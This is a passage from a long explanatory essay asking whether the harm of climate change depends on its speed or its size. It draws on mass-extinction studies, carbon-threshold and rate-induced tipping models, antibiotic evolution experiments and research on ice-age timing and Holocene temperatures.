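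Suppose the sea rose by 2 mm a year for twenty years at a hundred harbours, and then by 4 mm a year for another twenty. Winds and currents move the yearly level at each harbour up or down by about 4 cm. A twenty-year trend at one harbour then has a standard error of about 1.5 mm a year, and the difference between two such trends has a standard error of about 2.2 mm a year, which is larger than the real change of 2 mm a year. Only about 15 of the hundred gauges would show a significant acceleration, although the rate of rise had doubled at all of them. If the scatter were independent from harbour to harbour, averaging all hundred would cut the error to a tenth, and the acceleration would be unmistakable. Real harbours share winds and currents with their neighbours, so averaging reduces the error by less than this.

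A count of gauges without significant acceleration is therefore weak evidence that the rise is not accelerating. It would be strong evidence only if the tests could have detected an acceleration of the expected size. A faster average rise also doesn't mean that the rise is faster at every coast, and an engineer planning a sea wall needs the local figure.

Averaging can also hide a change concentrated in a few places. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) applied one model to temperatures across the globe up to early 2026 and found that acceleration emerged earlier and more clearly in some regions, particularly at high latitudes, than in the global average. In those regions, the signal was strong enough to outweigh the local noise.

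Records from single places are still easy to misread. For Potsdam in Germany, Aghaei and colleagues found that warming sped up in 1986, whether they started the record in 1930 or 1950. When they started it in 1970, the fitted date and both slopes changed, and a single straight line fit the data better than a bent one. An analysis can miss a change if the record starts too late to include enough of the earlier trend.

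## Does harm come from the speed of a change or its size?

If the world is warming by 0.35 °C per decade instead of 0.2, it will reach 2 °C about thirteen years sooner. If harm depends only on how warm the world gets, the same damage will come earlier, but if speed matters too, there will also be more damage at 2 °C. Fossils, mathematical models and experiments on bacteria all bear on whether speed matters.

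### What the great extinctions have in common

Five times in the past 450 million years, more than three-quarters of marine animal species died out. Song, Kemp and colleagues (2021), in *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions*, asked whether extinctions, both great and small, came with large temperature changes or with fast ones. (Kemp also led the study of 194 past temperature changes.)

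They divided the time from about 450 to 15 million years ago into 45 intervals of roughly 10 million years. For each interval, they found the largest warming or cooling of the sea surface, mostly in the tropics and subtropics, and divided it by the time it took. They then used about 850,000 fossil finds to calculate how many genera, or groups of closely related species, disappeared.

Extinction tended to be higher in intervals with larger changes and in those with faster changes. The rank correlation with extinction was 0.63 for size and 0.57 for speed, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

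These numbers are too close to show which matters more. Larger changes in the data also tended to be faster, so if only one of the two caused extinctions, the other would still correlate with them. Without the five great extinctions, the correlations fall to 0.54 for size and 0.42 for speed. Among the 20 intervals whose largest change was a warming, the correlations were about equal, at 0.76 for size and 0.78 for speed. Among the 25 whose largest change was a cooling, the correlation was stronger for size, at 0.53 against 0.31 for speed, and the 0.31 could easily be due to chance.

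The five great extinctions do stand apart from the rest.

| Extinction | Million years ago | Temperature change | Rate (°C per million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | about 443 | 8.4 °C cooling | 10 to 100 |
| Late Devonian | about 372 | 5.2 °C cooling | 10 to 100 |
| Permian-Triassic | about 252 | more than 10 °C warming | 100 to 1,000 |
| Triassic-Jurassic | about 201 | 7.4 °C warming | more than 10 |
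| End-Cretaceous | about 66 | 5.2 °C cooling | 10 to 100 |

Song and colleagues suggest that an extinction on the scale of the five major mass extinctions requires the temperature to change by more than about 5.2 °C, at a rate of more than 10 °C per million years. Outside those five, only the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum had warming that fast, and none of the lesser extinctions came with a change of more than 5.2 °C.

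Song and colleagues' speed threshold of 10 °C per million years is only 0.001 °C per century. The warming from 1970 to 2015 was about 2,000 times as fast, and even the Holocene's gentle cooling, at 0.08 °C per thousand years, was eight times as fast. Song and colleagues measured their rates over 50,000 to 6.5 million years, and rates measured over such long timespans come out low. Almost any change that we can measure over a century exceeds their speed threshold, so we can't use it to identify dangerous centuries and have to rely on the size threshold.

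Under the highest of the standard emissions scenarios, the world would be 5.2 °C warmer by about 2100 than before industrialisation. Song and colleagues predict that this would cause a mass extinction comparable to the five great extinctions of the past, even without any other human damage to nature. But they warn that the limits of the geological record complicate applying their thresholds to the present. Nobody can tell from the record how quickly the temperature changed over decades or centuries during the great extinctions.

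The size threshold of 5.2 °C comes from the surface of low-latitude seas, while the forecast for 2100 is a global average, so the two can't be compared directly. Land and the Arctic warm more than tropical water does, so the global average would have to rise by more than 5.2 °C before tropical seas warmed by that much. Judged by the global average, the warming at the end of the last ice age passed both thresholds, at about 5.5 °C and nearly 80 times the threshold speed, yet no mass extinction followed in the sea.

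Temperature may also be partly a marker for other causes. Song and colleagues don't rule out volcanic eruptions, acid water or a lack of oxygen, which often accompany climate change. The cooling at the end of the Cretaceous includes an "impact winter" of months to decades after the asteroid struck, so an average over hundreds of thousands of years is weak evidence of what killed the animals.

The best-understood way that warming itself kills is by leaving animals short of oxygen. Warm water holds less oxygen, and most marine animals need more of it as they warm up. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, describe a measure called the Metabolic Index, which divides the oxygen the water can supply to an animal by the oxygen the animal needs at rest. At a value of 1, the animal gets just enough oxygen to stay alive at rest. It needs a higher value to feed,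 grow and breed, and each species has a minimum value below which a population can't last. If warming lowers the index in a stretch of sea below that minimum, the species loses that habitat, whether the warming took a century or ten thousand years. Speed matters only because a slower change gives the species more time to move or evolve.

### A critical rate and a critical size

Daniel Rothman, a geophysicist at MIT, thinks either speed or size can be decisive, depending on how long the disturbance lasts. His paper *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system* (2017) starts from the old idea that species die out when their surroundings change faster than they can evolve. If the disturbance is carbon entering the sea, there should be a critical rate above which catastrophe follows.

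The size of a very short disturbance must matter, not just its rate. A tonne of carbon that enters the sea in one second does so at a rate of more than 30 million tonnes a year, yet it does no harm. Rothman proposed that a slow disturbance is catastrophic if it exceeds a critical rate and a fast one if it exceeds a critical size. The two rules must agree at some intermediate duration, called the crossover time, so the critical size equals the critical rate multiplied by the crossover time.

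He looked for the critical rate in 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle over the last 542 million years. Each changed the share of carbon-13 in rocks that formed in the sea. He used the size and duration of that change to calculate how much carbon had entered the water. He assumed that the carbon came from organic matter and that the flow grew steadily until the end of the event.

About half the events lie near the same rate, and Rothman explains this by a leak in the carbon cycle. Plants and plankton take up carbon, and nearly all of it returns when something eats them or they rot. A little organic matter sinks and turns into rock instead. In normal times, this burial removes about 23% of the carbon that enters the sea and air. If burial stopped completely, that carbon would stay in circulation. Any faster buildup would need an extra source of carbon, such as huge volcanic eruptions. Four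 of the five great extinctions lie above this limit, and nearly all the other events lie below it or close to it.

The crossover time is how long the ocean needs to restore its chemistry after a disturbance. When the sea becomes more acidic, it dissolves old shells on the sea floor, which gradually neutralises the acid. In the modern ocean this takes about 10,000 years.

At the normal rate of input, replacing all the carbon in the sea would take about 140,000 years. A flow that grows from zero to 23% of the normal input over 10,000 years therefore adds 0.23 × 10,000 ÷ (2 × 140,000), or about 0.8% of the sea's carbon. The sea contains about 38,000 billion tonnes of carbon, so the critical size is about 310 billion tonnes.

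On Rothman's theory, only the total amount of carbon matters for a disturbance that lasts a century, because that is far shorter than the crossover time of 10,000 years. The sea would face the same danger whether the critical amount, 310 billion tonnes, arrived in fifty years or five hundred. Spread over 10,000 years, that amount comes to 0.03 billion tonnes a year. The sea was absorbing about 2.3 billion tonnes a year when Rothman wrote, which is about 75 times the limit if speed alone is the test. But its total uptake since 1850 was about 155 billion tonnes, half the critical amount.

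By 2100, the total would reach roughly 300 billion tonnes under the strictest emissions scenario Rothman considered and about 540 billion under the highest. The MIT News headline, *Mathematics predicts a sixth mass extinction*, overstates this. Rothman says in the article that the ecological disasters would take about 10,000 years to play out.

The figure of 310 billion tonnes is very uncertain. Rothman put a margin of 50% on it "as a guide", because he could not calculate the real error. With that margin, the critical size could be anywhere from 155 billion tonnes, which the sea had already absorbed by 2017, to 465 billion, which is far more than it would absorb under the strictest scenario.

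His data also contain exceptions in both directions. The late Devonian extinction, for instance, falls well below the critical rate. Some palaeontologists think it wasn't really a mass extinction, because species died out at a normal pace while few new ones appeared. If they are right, and if an asteroid explains the end-Cretaceous extinction, both events can be set aside, and the smallest temperature change among Song and colleagues' remaining great extinctions is 7.4 °C instead of 5.2 °C.

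Four events, including the PETM, clearly exceeded the critical rate without causing a mass extinction. Rothman suggests that the PETM's carbon may have come from methane frozen in the sea floor, which contains much less carbon-13 than other organic matter. If so, less than half as much carbon would explain the isotope signal, and the PETM would fall below the critical rate.

This defence is weaker if the PETM's carbon came out quickly. Rothman gives the event 83,000 years, but most estimates from dating its onset are a few thousand. A release that short should count as fast, so the critical size applies. The ocean probably recovered more slowly then than it does now. If it took 40,000 years, about as long as the smaller warmings of the same epoch in his data, the critical size would have been about 1,250 billion tonnes. The usual estimates of the initial release are two to four times that,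 although some of the carbon stayed in the air. Few groups apart from the deep-sea foraminifera suffered heavy losses, so a disturbance can apparently pass Rothman's threshold without causing a mass extinction. His figure of 310 billion tonnes is therefore a reason for concern rather than a prediction of mass extinction.

MIT News' *Breaching a “carbon threshold” could lead to mass extinction* describes a model Rothman later built to explain why there should be a threshold. Plankton that build shells do badly in more acidic water. Their shells normally weigh down dead organic matter so that it sinks to the deep sea. With fewer shells, more carbon stays near the surface, which makes the water even more acidic.

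In the model, a modest addition of carbon causes mild acidification that soon fades. Above a threshold, the feedback produces a severe spike in acidity, and the sea takes tens of thousands of years to recover. Rothman compares this to a nerve cell, which either fires or doesn't. A faster flow of carbon brings the sea closer to the threshold, though less so if the flow is short. He finds that the effects of speed and duration roughly cancel today, which would put us about as close to the threshold as the Earth was during the long volcanic episodes of the past. But the model has only two equations, which describe the upper ocean. It shows how such a spike could happen, and the evidence that one did comes from the same record of carbon events, with the same exceptions.

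### When a system can't keep up

In both of Rothman's cases, danger begins when the amount or flow of carbon passes a limit. Some systems can cope with any amount of change if it is slow enough. Collapse caused by speed alone is called rate-induced tipping.

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes rate-induced tipping from two better-known kinds of collapse. In the first, conditions reach a level at which the system's stable state disappears. In the second, random shocks knock the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state never disappears but moves too quickly for the system to follow. If we picture the Holocene as a ball in a cup, the cup keeps its depth but moves sideways so fast that the ball goes over the rim.

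The standard model is a single equation:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − m

Here x is the state of the system, λ is an outside condition such as temperature, and m is a fixed positive number. If λ stays constant, the system can rest at two points, x = −λ − √m and x = −λ + √m. The first is stable, so the system returns to it after a small push. The second is a threshold above which x grows without limit. Both points exist at every value of λ and stay the same distance apart, so no level of λ is dangerous in itself.

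Now let λ rise steadily at speed r. It helps to follow y = x + λ, which measures where the system is in relation to its moving stable point. Since λ adds r to the rate of change, the equation becomes:

dy/dt = y² − m + r

The resting points are now y = −√(m − r) and y = +√(m − r). The faster λ rises, the further the system lags behind and the closer it comes to the edge. When r equals m, the two points merge. Above that speed, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so the system always escapes.

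This assumes that λ rises forever, but real changes stop. Suppose m is 1, the system starts at its stable point, and λ rises at a constant speed and then stops. The system escapes if it has passed the edge when the rise ends, and otherwise it returns. Solving the equation gives the total rise in λ needed for the system to escape.

| Speed of the rise (r) | Total rise needed for escape |
|---|---|
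| 0.9 | no rise is large enough |
| 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| instant | 2 |

Below the critical speed of 1, the system survives any amount of change. Just above it, the system escapes its stable state only if the change continues for a long time. The faster the change, the smaller the total change needed for escape, but that total never falls below 2. For very fast changes, the outcome depends almost entirely on size, as in Rothman's rule for short disturbances.

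*Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2023) lists places where researchers think critical rates exist. One is peat, the waterlogged, carbon-rich soil of bogs. The microbes that rot it give off heat, which escapes if the air warms slowly. If the air warms quickly, the heat builds up, the microbes work faster, and the soil can suddenly heat up and release its carbon. Another example is coastal marshes, where plants trap mud, so the ground can rise with the sea for a very long time. If the sea rises faster than the mud builds up, the marsh drowns. A marsh might therefore survive a metre of sea-level rise over a thousand years but drown if the same rise took fifty.

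A rate of change can be critical even if it looks slow compared with the system's speed of recovery. This happens when a small change in conditions moves the stable state a long way. A system that recovers from ordinary shocks within a year may therefore fail to follow a trend that takes decades.

Staying below the critical rate isn't entirely safe either. In the equation, at three-quarters of the critical speed, the gap between the system and its edge is half as wide as when nothing is changing, so a smaller shock will push it over. Deeley, Ashwin and Feudel (2026), in *Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system*, measured this effect in a simple model of a nerve cell subject to both random disturbances and a steady change. Even when the change was too slow to tip the system by itself, it made a large excursion exponentially more likely than the random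 disturbances alone did. Weather constantly disturbs the climate at random, so a critical rate from a model without such disturbances will tend to overstate how fast the climate can safely change.

In some models, harm depends on neither the speed nor the size of a change alone. Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, studied a population that shrinks when it falls below a minimum size, for instance because its members can't find mates. That minimum changes over time. The population dies out if the pressure accumulated over the years exceeds a limit that depends on its starting size, so a brief crisis may do less damage than a milder one that lasts for decades. Yoshioka fitted the model to the membership of Japan's inland fishing cooperatives from 1963 to 2023, which grew and then declined.

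These models show that speed alone can cause a collapse, but finding out whether a particular bog or marsh is close to one requires measuring how fast its soil loses heat or gains mud.

### The same dose at different speeds

Unlike a bog, a population of living things can evolve. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when a population adapts to new conditions in time to avoid dying out.

*Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) explains that theorists treat steady and abrupt changes differently. If the climate warms steadily, the best value of some trait, such as the date on which a bird lays its eggs, shifts steadily too. The population evolves towards that value but ends up lagging behind it by a fixed amount, which is larger when the change is faster. Beyond a critical rate, the population is so poorly adapted that deaths outnumber births until it dies out. Random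 bad years can drive it extinct even at lower rates.

If a change is abrupt, the population starts to shrink at once and has to adapt before it dies out. Because the change is nearly instantaneous, the outcome depends on its size rather than its speed. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* explains that adaptation can save a population only if the population is large to begin with and not too badly adapted immediately after the change.

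The clearest test of speed is an experiment that Lindsey, Gallie, Taylor and Kerr published in 2013. Macmillan's *Apply What You've Learned*, a biology textbook exercise, describes the design. The researchers grew 1,255 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, repeatedly moving each to fresh liquid. All the populations started without the antibiotic rifampicin and ended at the same high concentration of it. One group went to the full dose immediately after the first transfer, a second reached it in steps by the halfway point, and a third only at the end.

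Populations were more likely to die out when the dose rose suddenly than when it rose gradually. The final dose was the same for all of them, so its size can't explain the difference. However, the populations given the full dose at once also spent far longer at it than those that reached it only at the end, so part of the difference could come from longer exposure, as in Yoshioka's model.

A gradual rise in dose helps bacteria because it gives partial resistance a chance to spread. A mutation that protects only against a low dose is useless to bacteria exposed to a high dose from the start. When the dose rises gradually, bacteria with the mutation multiply, and some of their descendants may then acquire further mutations.

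The effect is not limited to *E. coli*. In *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, researchers raised the drug concentration by 50% or 100% at each step, and lines of bacteria died out once the increases became faster than the bacteria could adapt to. In *The limit of resistance to salinity in the freshwater cyanobacterium Microcystis aeruginosa*, the highest salt level that a photosynthetic microbe could survive depended on how fast the salt had risen.

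When every change is sudden, the harm depends mainly on the size of the change. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) exposed hundreds of bacterial populations to different doses of the antibiotic streptomycin. All the treated populations shrank at first, and those that shrank least were the most likely to recover. Larger and more genetically varied populations also did better, as evolutionary rescue theory predicts.

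### From bacteria to birds and trees

Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, find that most experiments on whether evolution can save a population used microbes, which are easy to study but have unusually large populations and short generations. In these experiments, stress often only slows the bacteria's growth, and a population dies out because it can't replace the members it loses each time the researchers move a sample to fresh liquid. Researchers rarely manage to show that evolution saved a population in nature, because they would have to follow it for many generations and show that conditions hadn't simply improved.

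Whether a change is fast for a species depends greatly on the species' generation time. If the world warms by 0.2 to 0.35 °C per decade, an annual plant experiences a gradual warming of 0.02 to 0.035 °C per generation. A tree that takes fifty years to reproduce experiences 1 to 1.75 °C per generation, which is close to a sudden jump.

Recent work suggests that the safe speed is low even for species that can evolve. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* measures speed in standard deviations, which describe how much a trait typically varies between individuals. Its median population changed by about 0.056 standard deviations per generation, and the median time to extinction was 141 generations. Populations commonly survived for long only when their surroundings changed slowly.

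Evolution can also fail abruptly. Chevin and Bridle describe models in which natural selection on a trait weakens once a population is far from the trait's best value. The population then falls further behind, which weakens selection again, and this continues until the population dies out. This is a form of rate-induced tipping, because the population could have adapted to every condition along the way if the change had been slower.

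But a population can be poorly adapted without declining. Great tits in one Dutch population laid their eggs on dates that no longer suited the conditions and raised fewer young as a result. The surviving young faced less competition, so a larger share of them lived to breed the next year, and the population did not shrink. Great tits produce many more chicks than they need to replace themselves. A species that barely replaces itself would not have this surplus.

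### How long each system takes to respond

In Rothman's theory, the tipping model and the experiments on bacteria, whether speed or size matters depends on how long the change lasts compared with the time the system needs to respond. If the change lasts much longer than the response time, the system can respond while it is happening, and the speed determines whether it keeps up. If the change ends long before the system has responded, only its size matters. If the two times are similar, both speed and size matter, and a faster change does damage at a smaller size.

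Today's warming is sudden for some systems and slow for others. The ocean's chemistry takes about 10,000 years to recover, so a few centuries of emissions are practically instantaneous for it, and releasing the same carbon half as fast would do little to protect it. A marsh adds mud every year, and insects produce a new generation at least once a year. Both can adapt within a century if the change is slow enough, so halving its speed could determine whether they survive.

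Forests resemble the ocean more than the marsh, because the total warming will largely determine how much of its present range a slow-growing species loses. If the climate warms by 2 °C over a century, a tree that takes fifty years to reproduce has only two generations in which to evolve, and trees also spread slowly. The speed still has some effect, because slower warming would let the trees occupy more new ground before the old ground became too hot.

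Even a fast-evolving species has little ability to adapt past some limits. Chevin and Bridle call a limit hard if overcoming it would take fundamental changes to an animal's body, which usually take far longer to evolve than a population has. Song and colleagues cite mass bleaching of coral reefs after about 1 °C of global warming, and models in which reefs decline much more widely above 2 °C. Slower warming gives corals more time to adapt or spread to cooler water, but it only postpones the loss if they can do neither.

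Human responses also vary in speed. A farmer can sow a different variety of wheat next year, but moving a port may take decades. A population's history can matter too, because it determines which conditions its members are adapted to when the change begins.

Reaching 2 °C thirteen years sooner therefore makes little difference to the ocean's chemistry or to a slow-growing tree, for which thirty years is already a short time. It makes a larger difference to a marsh that can only just keep up with the rising sea, and to a city halfway through building a flood barrier.

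## Does it matter which way the long trend was going?

Two warmings of the same size and speed can do different amounts of harm if the animals and plants living through them have different histories. Some people go further and argue that the present rise is harmless, or even welcome, because it reverses a long decline. They may mean the fall in carbon dioxide over tens of millions of years, or the slow cooling that would have led to the next ice age.

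### Carbon dioxide's long fall

The US Energy Department's 2025 review presents rising carbon dioxide as a welcome reversal of a long decline. Plants use carbon dioxide to grow, and most grow faster when there is more of it. One model of the PETM starts with carbon dioxide at 834 ppm. The level was 280 ppm before industrialisation, and in the last ice age it was about a third lower, according to MIT, or roughly 190 ppm. Many plants grow poorly at that level. On this view, people are returning the air to a state that suited plants better.

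Carbon dioxide fell very slowly over the long term, from 834 ppm at the PETM 56 million years ago to 280 ppm before industrialisation, an average of about 10 ppm per million years. People have since added nearly 150 ppm, which reverses about fifteen million years of decline at that rate. The low levels of the ice ages are better evidence for the argument that plants need more carbon dioxide, because those drops were much faster. But plants survived them, and the level recovered naturally each time. Even if more carbon dioxide would help plants, that is no reason to add it within two centuries.

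The argument also assumes that a return to earlier conditions is safe for the species alive now. Kennedy's oxygen example shows that this isn't guaranteed, but a large fossil study gives the assumption some support.

### Warming after cooling, and warming after warming

Mathes, van Dijk and colleagues (2021), in *Extinction risk controlled by interaction of long-term and short-term climate change*, asked whether a temperature change raises extinction risk more when it continues an earlier trend than when it reverses one. They studied extinct genera from eight groups, each with more than 400 genera: arthropods, bivalves (such as clams), gastropods (such as snails), cnidarians (such as corals), echinoderms (such as sea urchins), foraminifera, mammals, and reptiles (including birds and dinosaurs).

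They divided roughly the last 485 million years into 80 geological stages, which average about six million years each. Oxygen isotopes in shells from tropical and subtropical seas gave them a temperature for each stage. For every stage in which a genus lived, they noted whether it survived or died out, and calculated two numbers:

- the short-term change, which is the change in temperature since the previous stage;
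- the long-term trend, which is the slope of the temperature over the one to ten stages before that.

In the statistical model, the chance of extinction depends on the long-term trend multiplied by the change, so the same warming can be more dangerous after one history than after another. For each group, the researchers tried trends of different lengths and kept the one that best predicted the extinctions.

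Gregor Mathes writes in *Even the past has a history*, his account of the work, that a warming of 2 °C, for example, would lead to more extinction after a long warming than after a long cooling. He compares this to his mood, which drops after five dark days in winter, when he is already short of vitamin D, but not after five dark days in summer.

Including the long-term trend improved the model for seven of the eight groups. In arthropods, bivalves, foraminifera, mammals and reptiles, a short-term change in the same direction as the trend raised the extinction risk by 10 to 40%, compared with a change in the opposite direction. The largest increases came from short-term cooling that added to long-term cooling, at 40% for mammals and 33% for foraminifera. The 40% became the headline figure, but it is the least secure of these numbers, because short-term cooling in mammals was the only case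 where adding the long-term trend made the model fit worse.

Mathes and colleagues tested whether the method produces such results by itself. When they ran it on thousands of simulated genera that died out at random, the effect was close to zero. The model also fitted slightly better without the five mass extinctions, so those events can't explain the pattern.

Their preferred explanation is that a lineage keeps its tolerance for the conditions it once lived in. After a long cooling, more cooling moves the lineage further from the climate that suits it, and warming brings it closer again. The trend that predicted extinction best went back 5 to 24 million years for arthropods, foraminifera and reptiles, and 24 to 60 million for the other groups. But the same pattern could arise if species spread too slowly to keep up with a trend, or if the loss of one species leads to the loss of others that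 depend on it. Mathes says that establishing the cause will take more research.

The researchers suggest that this could explain why the PETM caused relatively few extinctions, since the world had cooled during the late Cretaceous. But the Cretaceous ended ten million years before the PETM, and the world had already been warming for a few million years when the PETM began, which weakens the example. Whether the PETM reversed a trend or continued one therefore depends on how far back we start.

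Other work suggests that breaking with a long trend may be dangerous too. *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* links greater vulnerability to shifts from one long-lasting climate state to another. Its measure of vulnerability depends partly on turnover, which counts the genera that appear as well as those that vanish. This matters because cooling on top of a long cooling trend seems to increase both appearances and losses. *Deep-time climate legacies affect origination rates of marine genera* reports that such cooling made new marine genera 27.8% more likely to appear.

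### From geological stages to a single century

In a University of Bayreuth press release, *New study* (2021), Mathes says it is very possible that today's warming "does not threaten global biodiversity as much as some predictions assume". Some extinction forecasts estimate how vulnerable each group is from fossils of the last 66 million years, when the world was mostly cooling and short-term coolings were more common than short-term warmings. These forecasts therefore rely largely on cases in which the short-term change added to the long-term trend, while today's warming runs against it.

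This is a reasonable inference, but applying it to the next hundred years is a big step. The study's "short-term" changes are differences between stages that last millions of years. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, a small part of an average stage, and a warming lasting a few centuries would barely show at that scale, as in Judd and colleagues' curve. Mathes and colleagues expect the effect to hold over centuries too, but leave testing this to future research. *Marine biological responses to abrupt climate change in deep time* (2024), a review of the fossil evidence, lists the role of long-term climate history among the open questions. Mathes and colleagues also left out every genus alive today, so their evidence about living animals is indirect.

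It isn't even clear which trend counts for a living species. Today's warming reverses the cooling of the last 40 million years but continues the warming of about 5.5 °C over the last 17,000 years, as the ice age ended. A tree or beetle species that is a million years old has gone through about ten ice ages, with several degrees of cooling and warming each time. The average temperature of a geological stage doesn't show these swings.

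The warm periods between ice ages do suggest how much warmth living species have survived. *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) estimates that the last one, around 125,000 years ago, peaked at about 1.8 °C above the 1880–1920 average, and cites other estimates of 1.7 and 2 °C. *Paleoclimate Implications for Human-Made Climate Change* (2011) puts that period and an earlier one less than 1 °C above the Holocene's peak. The world is now at about 1.4 °C, so most living species are still within or near a range their ancestors survived.

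The world will probably leave that range within a few decades. The next warmer case in the 2012 paper is the early Pliocene, more than 3.6 million years ago, when the world was about 3 °C warmer than in the Holocene. Many of today's species did not exist then. Some may have inherited a tolerance for that much heat, as Mathes and colleagues' explanation would predict, but few have needed it since.

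Tolerance also doesn't solve the problem of speed, because a tree whose ancestors grew further north 125,000 years ago still has to spread there again. Warming that passed the temperature threshold Song and colleagues propose for mass extinction would make the world far warmer than it was in the last warm period, whatever trend came before it.

### How far away was the next ice age?

People who welcome the warming because it prevents an ice age are right that an ice age would be terrible, and probably right that emissions have delayed the next one.

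Ice ages begin when changes in the Earth's orbit weaken the summer sun in the far north, so snow lasts through the summer and builds up into ice sheets. The ice reflects sunlight, and changes in the ocean then store more carbon dioxide in deep water. Both effects cool the planet. How weak the summer sun has to be to start an ice age depends on how much carbon dioxide is in the air.

Talento, Willeit and Ganopolski (2024), in *New estimation of critical insolation–CO2 relationship for triggering glacial inception*, calculated this threshold with a climate model that includes ice sheets. They took 19 orbital arrangements from the last 400,000 years, each from a time when the northern summer sun was at its weakest. For each one, they ran the model with 500 ppm of carbon dioxide, lowered the level by 5 ppm and ran it again, until enough ice grew to lower the sea by 15 metres, counting the ice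 already on Greenland. Their results fit the formula

critical sunlight = 465 − 75 × ln(CO₂ / 280)

Here sunlight is the summer maximum at 65° north, in watts per square metre, and CO₂ is in ppm. An ice age can begin if sunlight falls below a critical value, which is 465 at 280 ppm and about 433 at today's 426 ppm. The weakest summer sunlight in the 19 cases was about 431. So at today's CO₂ level only the most extreme orbit of the last 400,000 years could start an ice age, and above roughly 450 ppm none of them could. An earlier model gave almost the same formula.

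Researchers disagree about when the next ice age would have begun without human emissions. The Potsdam researchers who built that earlier model estimated that it would have begun in about 50,000 years, and that total emissions of 1,000 to 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon would delay it by at least 100,000 years. Describing how much people now affect the planet, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, one of the researchers, said in *Human-made climate change may be suppressing the next ice age* (2016) that "an epoch could be ushered in which might be dubbed the Deglacial".

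Barker, Lisiecki and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct roles for precession, obliquity and eccentricity in Pleistocene 100kyr glacial cycles*, expect a much earlier date. They compared the shapes of past ice ages in deep-sea records with two cycles in the Earth's motion. One is obliquity, the tilt of the Earth's axis. The other is precession, a wobble of the axis that changes the season in which the Earth is closest to the sun. They found that the length of each warm period depended on how far apart the two cycles peaked as the previous ice age ended. From that pattern they estimate that the ice sheets would grow fastest about 7,700 years from now without human influence, give or take 3,400 years.

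The estimates differ mainly because the researchers weigh the two cycles differently. Earth's orbit is now nearly circular, so the wobble matters less. Models that depend mostly on the wobble therefore produce no summers cool enough to start an ice age for tens of thousands of years. Barker and colleagues think the tilt determines when ice begins to grow, and the tilt is already decreasing.

Even the earliest of these dates is thousands of years away, and the cooling, which has not begun, would have been gradual. Cooling by 5.5 °C over 50,000 years would have been a rate of about 0.01 °C per century, compared with 2 to 3.5 °C per century for the present warming. The 0.6 °C of warming between now and 2 °C would offset more than five thousand years of cooling at that rate.

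Preventing an ice age doesn't require more emissions either. According to Barker and colleagues, an ice age is highly unlikely to begin while carbon dioxide stays above its pre-industrial level, and carbon dioxide is already about 50% above that. If people ten thousand years from now saw ice sheets starting to grow, they could release carbon then. So the danger of an ice age is a reason not to lower carbon dioxide far below 280 ppm, but it does little to justify raising it from 426 to 500.

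### Was the Holocene cooling at all?

The present warming may be reversing a slow cooling over the last 6,500 years. That cooling appears in natural records, but most climate models instead show warming over the period, caused by a slight rise in greenhouse gases and the melting of the last remnants of the great ice sheets.

Essell, Esper and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Holocene temperature conundrum* (2024) that the temperature records and the models only seem to conflict. About 60% of the 1,319 records in the main database come from north of 45°, which is only about 15% of the Earth's surface. Many of them, such as pollen records, mainly reflect the growing season. Northern summer sunlight has weakened over the Holocene, and models also show northern summers cooling. On this account, researchers have been comparing records of northern summers with simulated temperatures for the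 whole planet over the whole year.

If so, the yearly global average may have risen all along. Rutgers' *Revised Holocene temperature record affirms role of greenhouse gases in recent millennia* describes a study that came to a similar conclusion. The study found that the first half of the Holocene was colder than industrial times, and that today is the warmest time in 10,000 years.

*Spatial patterns of Holocene temperature changes over mid-latitude Eurasia* gives evidence against the idea that a bias towards summer caused the apparent cooling. If such a bias were the cause, the trend should depend more on the kind of record than on the place. Instead, the same kind of record shows different trends in different parts of Eurasia, while different kinds of record agree within each part. The evidence covers only mid-latitude Eurasia.

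The trend is clearer for the last thousand years before industrialisation because the records are better. *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025) finds that the world cooled by 0.18 °C between 850 and 1850, with a likely range of 0.06 to 0.29 °C. Models tend to show less cooling, or even slight warming. At the present rate of 0.2 to 0.35 °C per decade, warming offsets 0.18 °C of cooling in five to nine years.

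If the world cooled over the Holocene, the first part of the modern warming only returned it to a temperature that early farmers had known. On Kaufman's central estimate, this was the first 0.7 °C, about half of the warming so far. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* cites estimates of the earlier warm peak ranging from 0.1 to more than 0.4 °C, and others that show no peak. If there was no peak, almost all the modern warming has taken the world beyond any earlier Holocene temperature, and it has continued a rise instead of reversing a decline.

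The answer also affects how much warming we should expect. If the models are right, researchers need better ways to infer past temperatures from natural records, and forecasts stay as they are. If the natural records are right, the models are missing something. According to Northern Arizona University, Kaufman thinks they underestimate feedbacks that amplify warming, and his co-author Ellie Broadman cites shrinking Arctic sea ice and changing vegetation in what are now deserts as regional changes that affect the whole planet. If the Holocene did cool, the warming so far would look less unusual, but there would also be reason to expect more warming from the same emissions.

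## What the past supplies as a base rate, and which past to use

Calling the present warming unusual means claiming that such warmings are rare, whether or not the Holocene was cooling. Supporting that claim requires choosing a size of change, a timespan and a period of the past, dividing the period into windows of that timespan, and finding the share of windows in which the change was at least that large.

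Each choice can change the answer. The hypothetical lake from earlier had nine readings a century apart: 0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 1.2, 1.9, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.8 °C. It warmed by at least 0.5 °C in three of the eight centuries, but in only one of the last four. It never warmed by 1 °C in a century.

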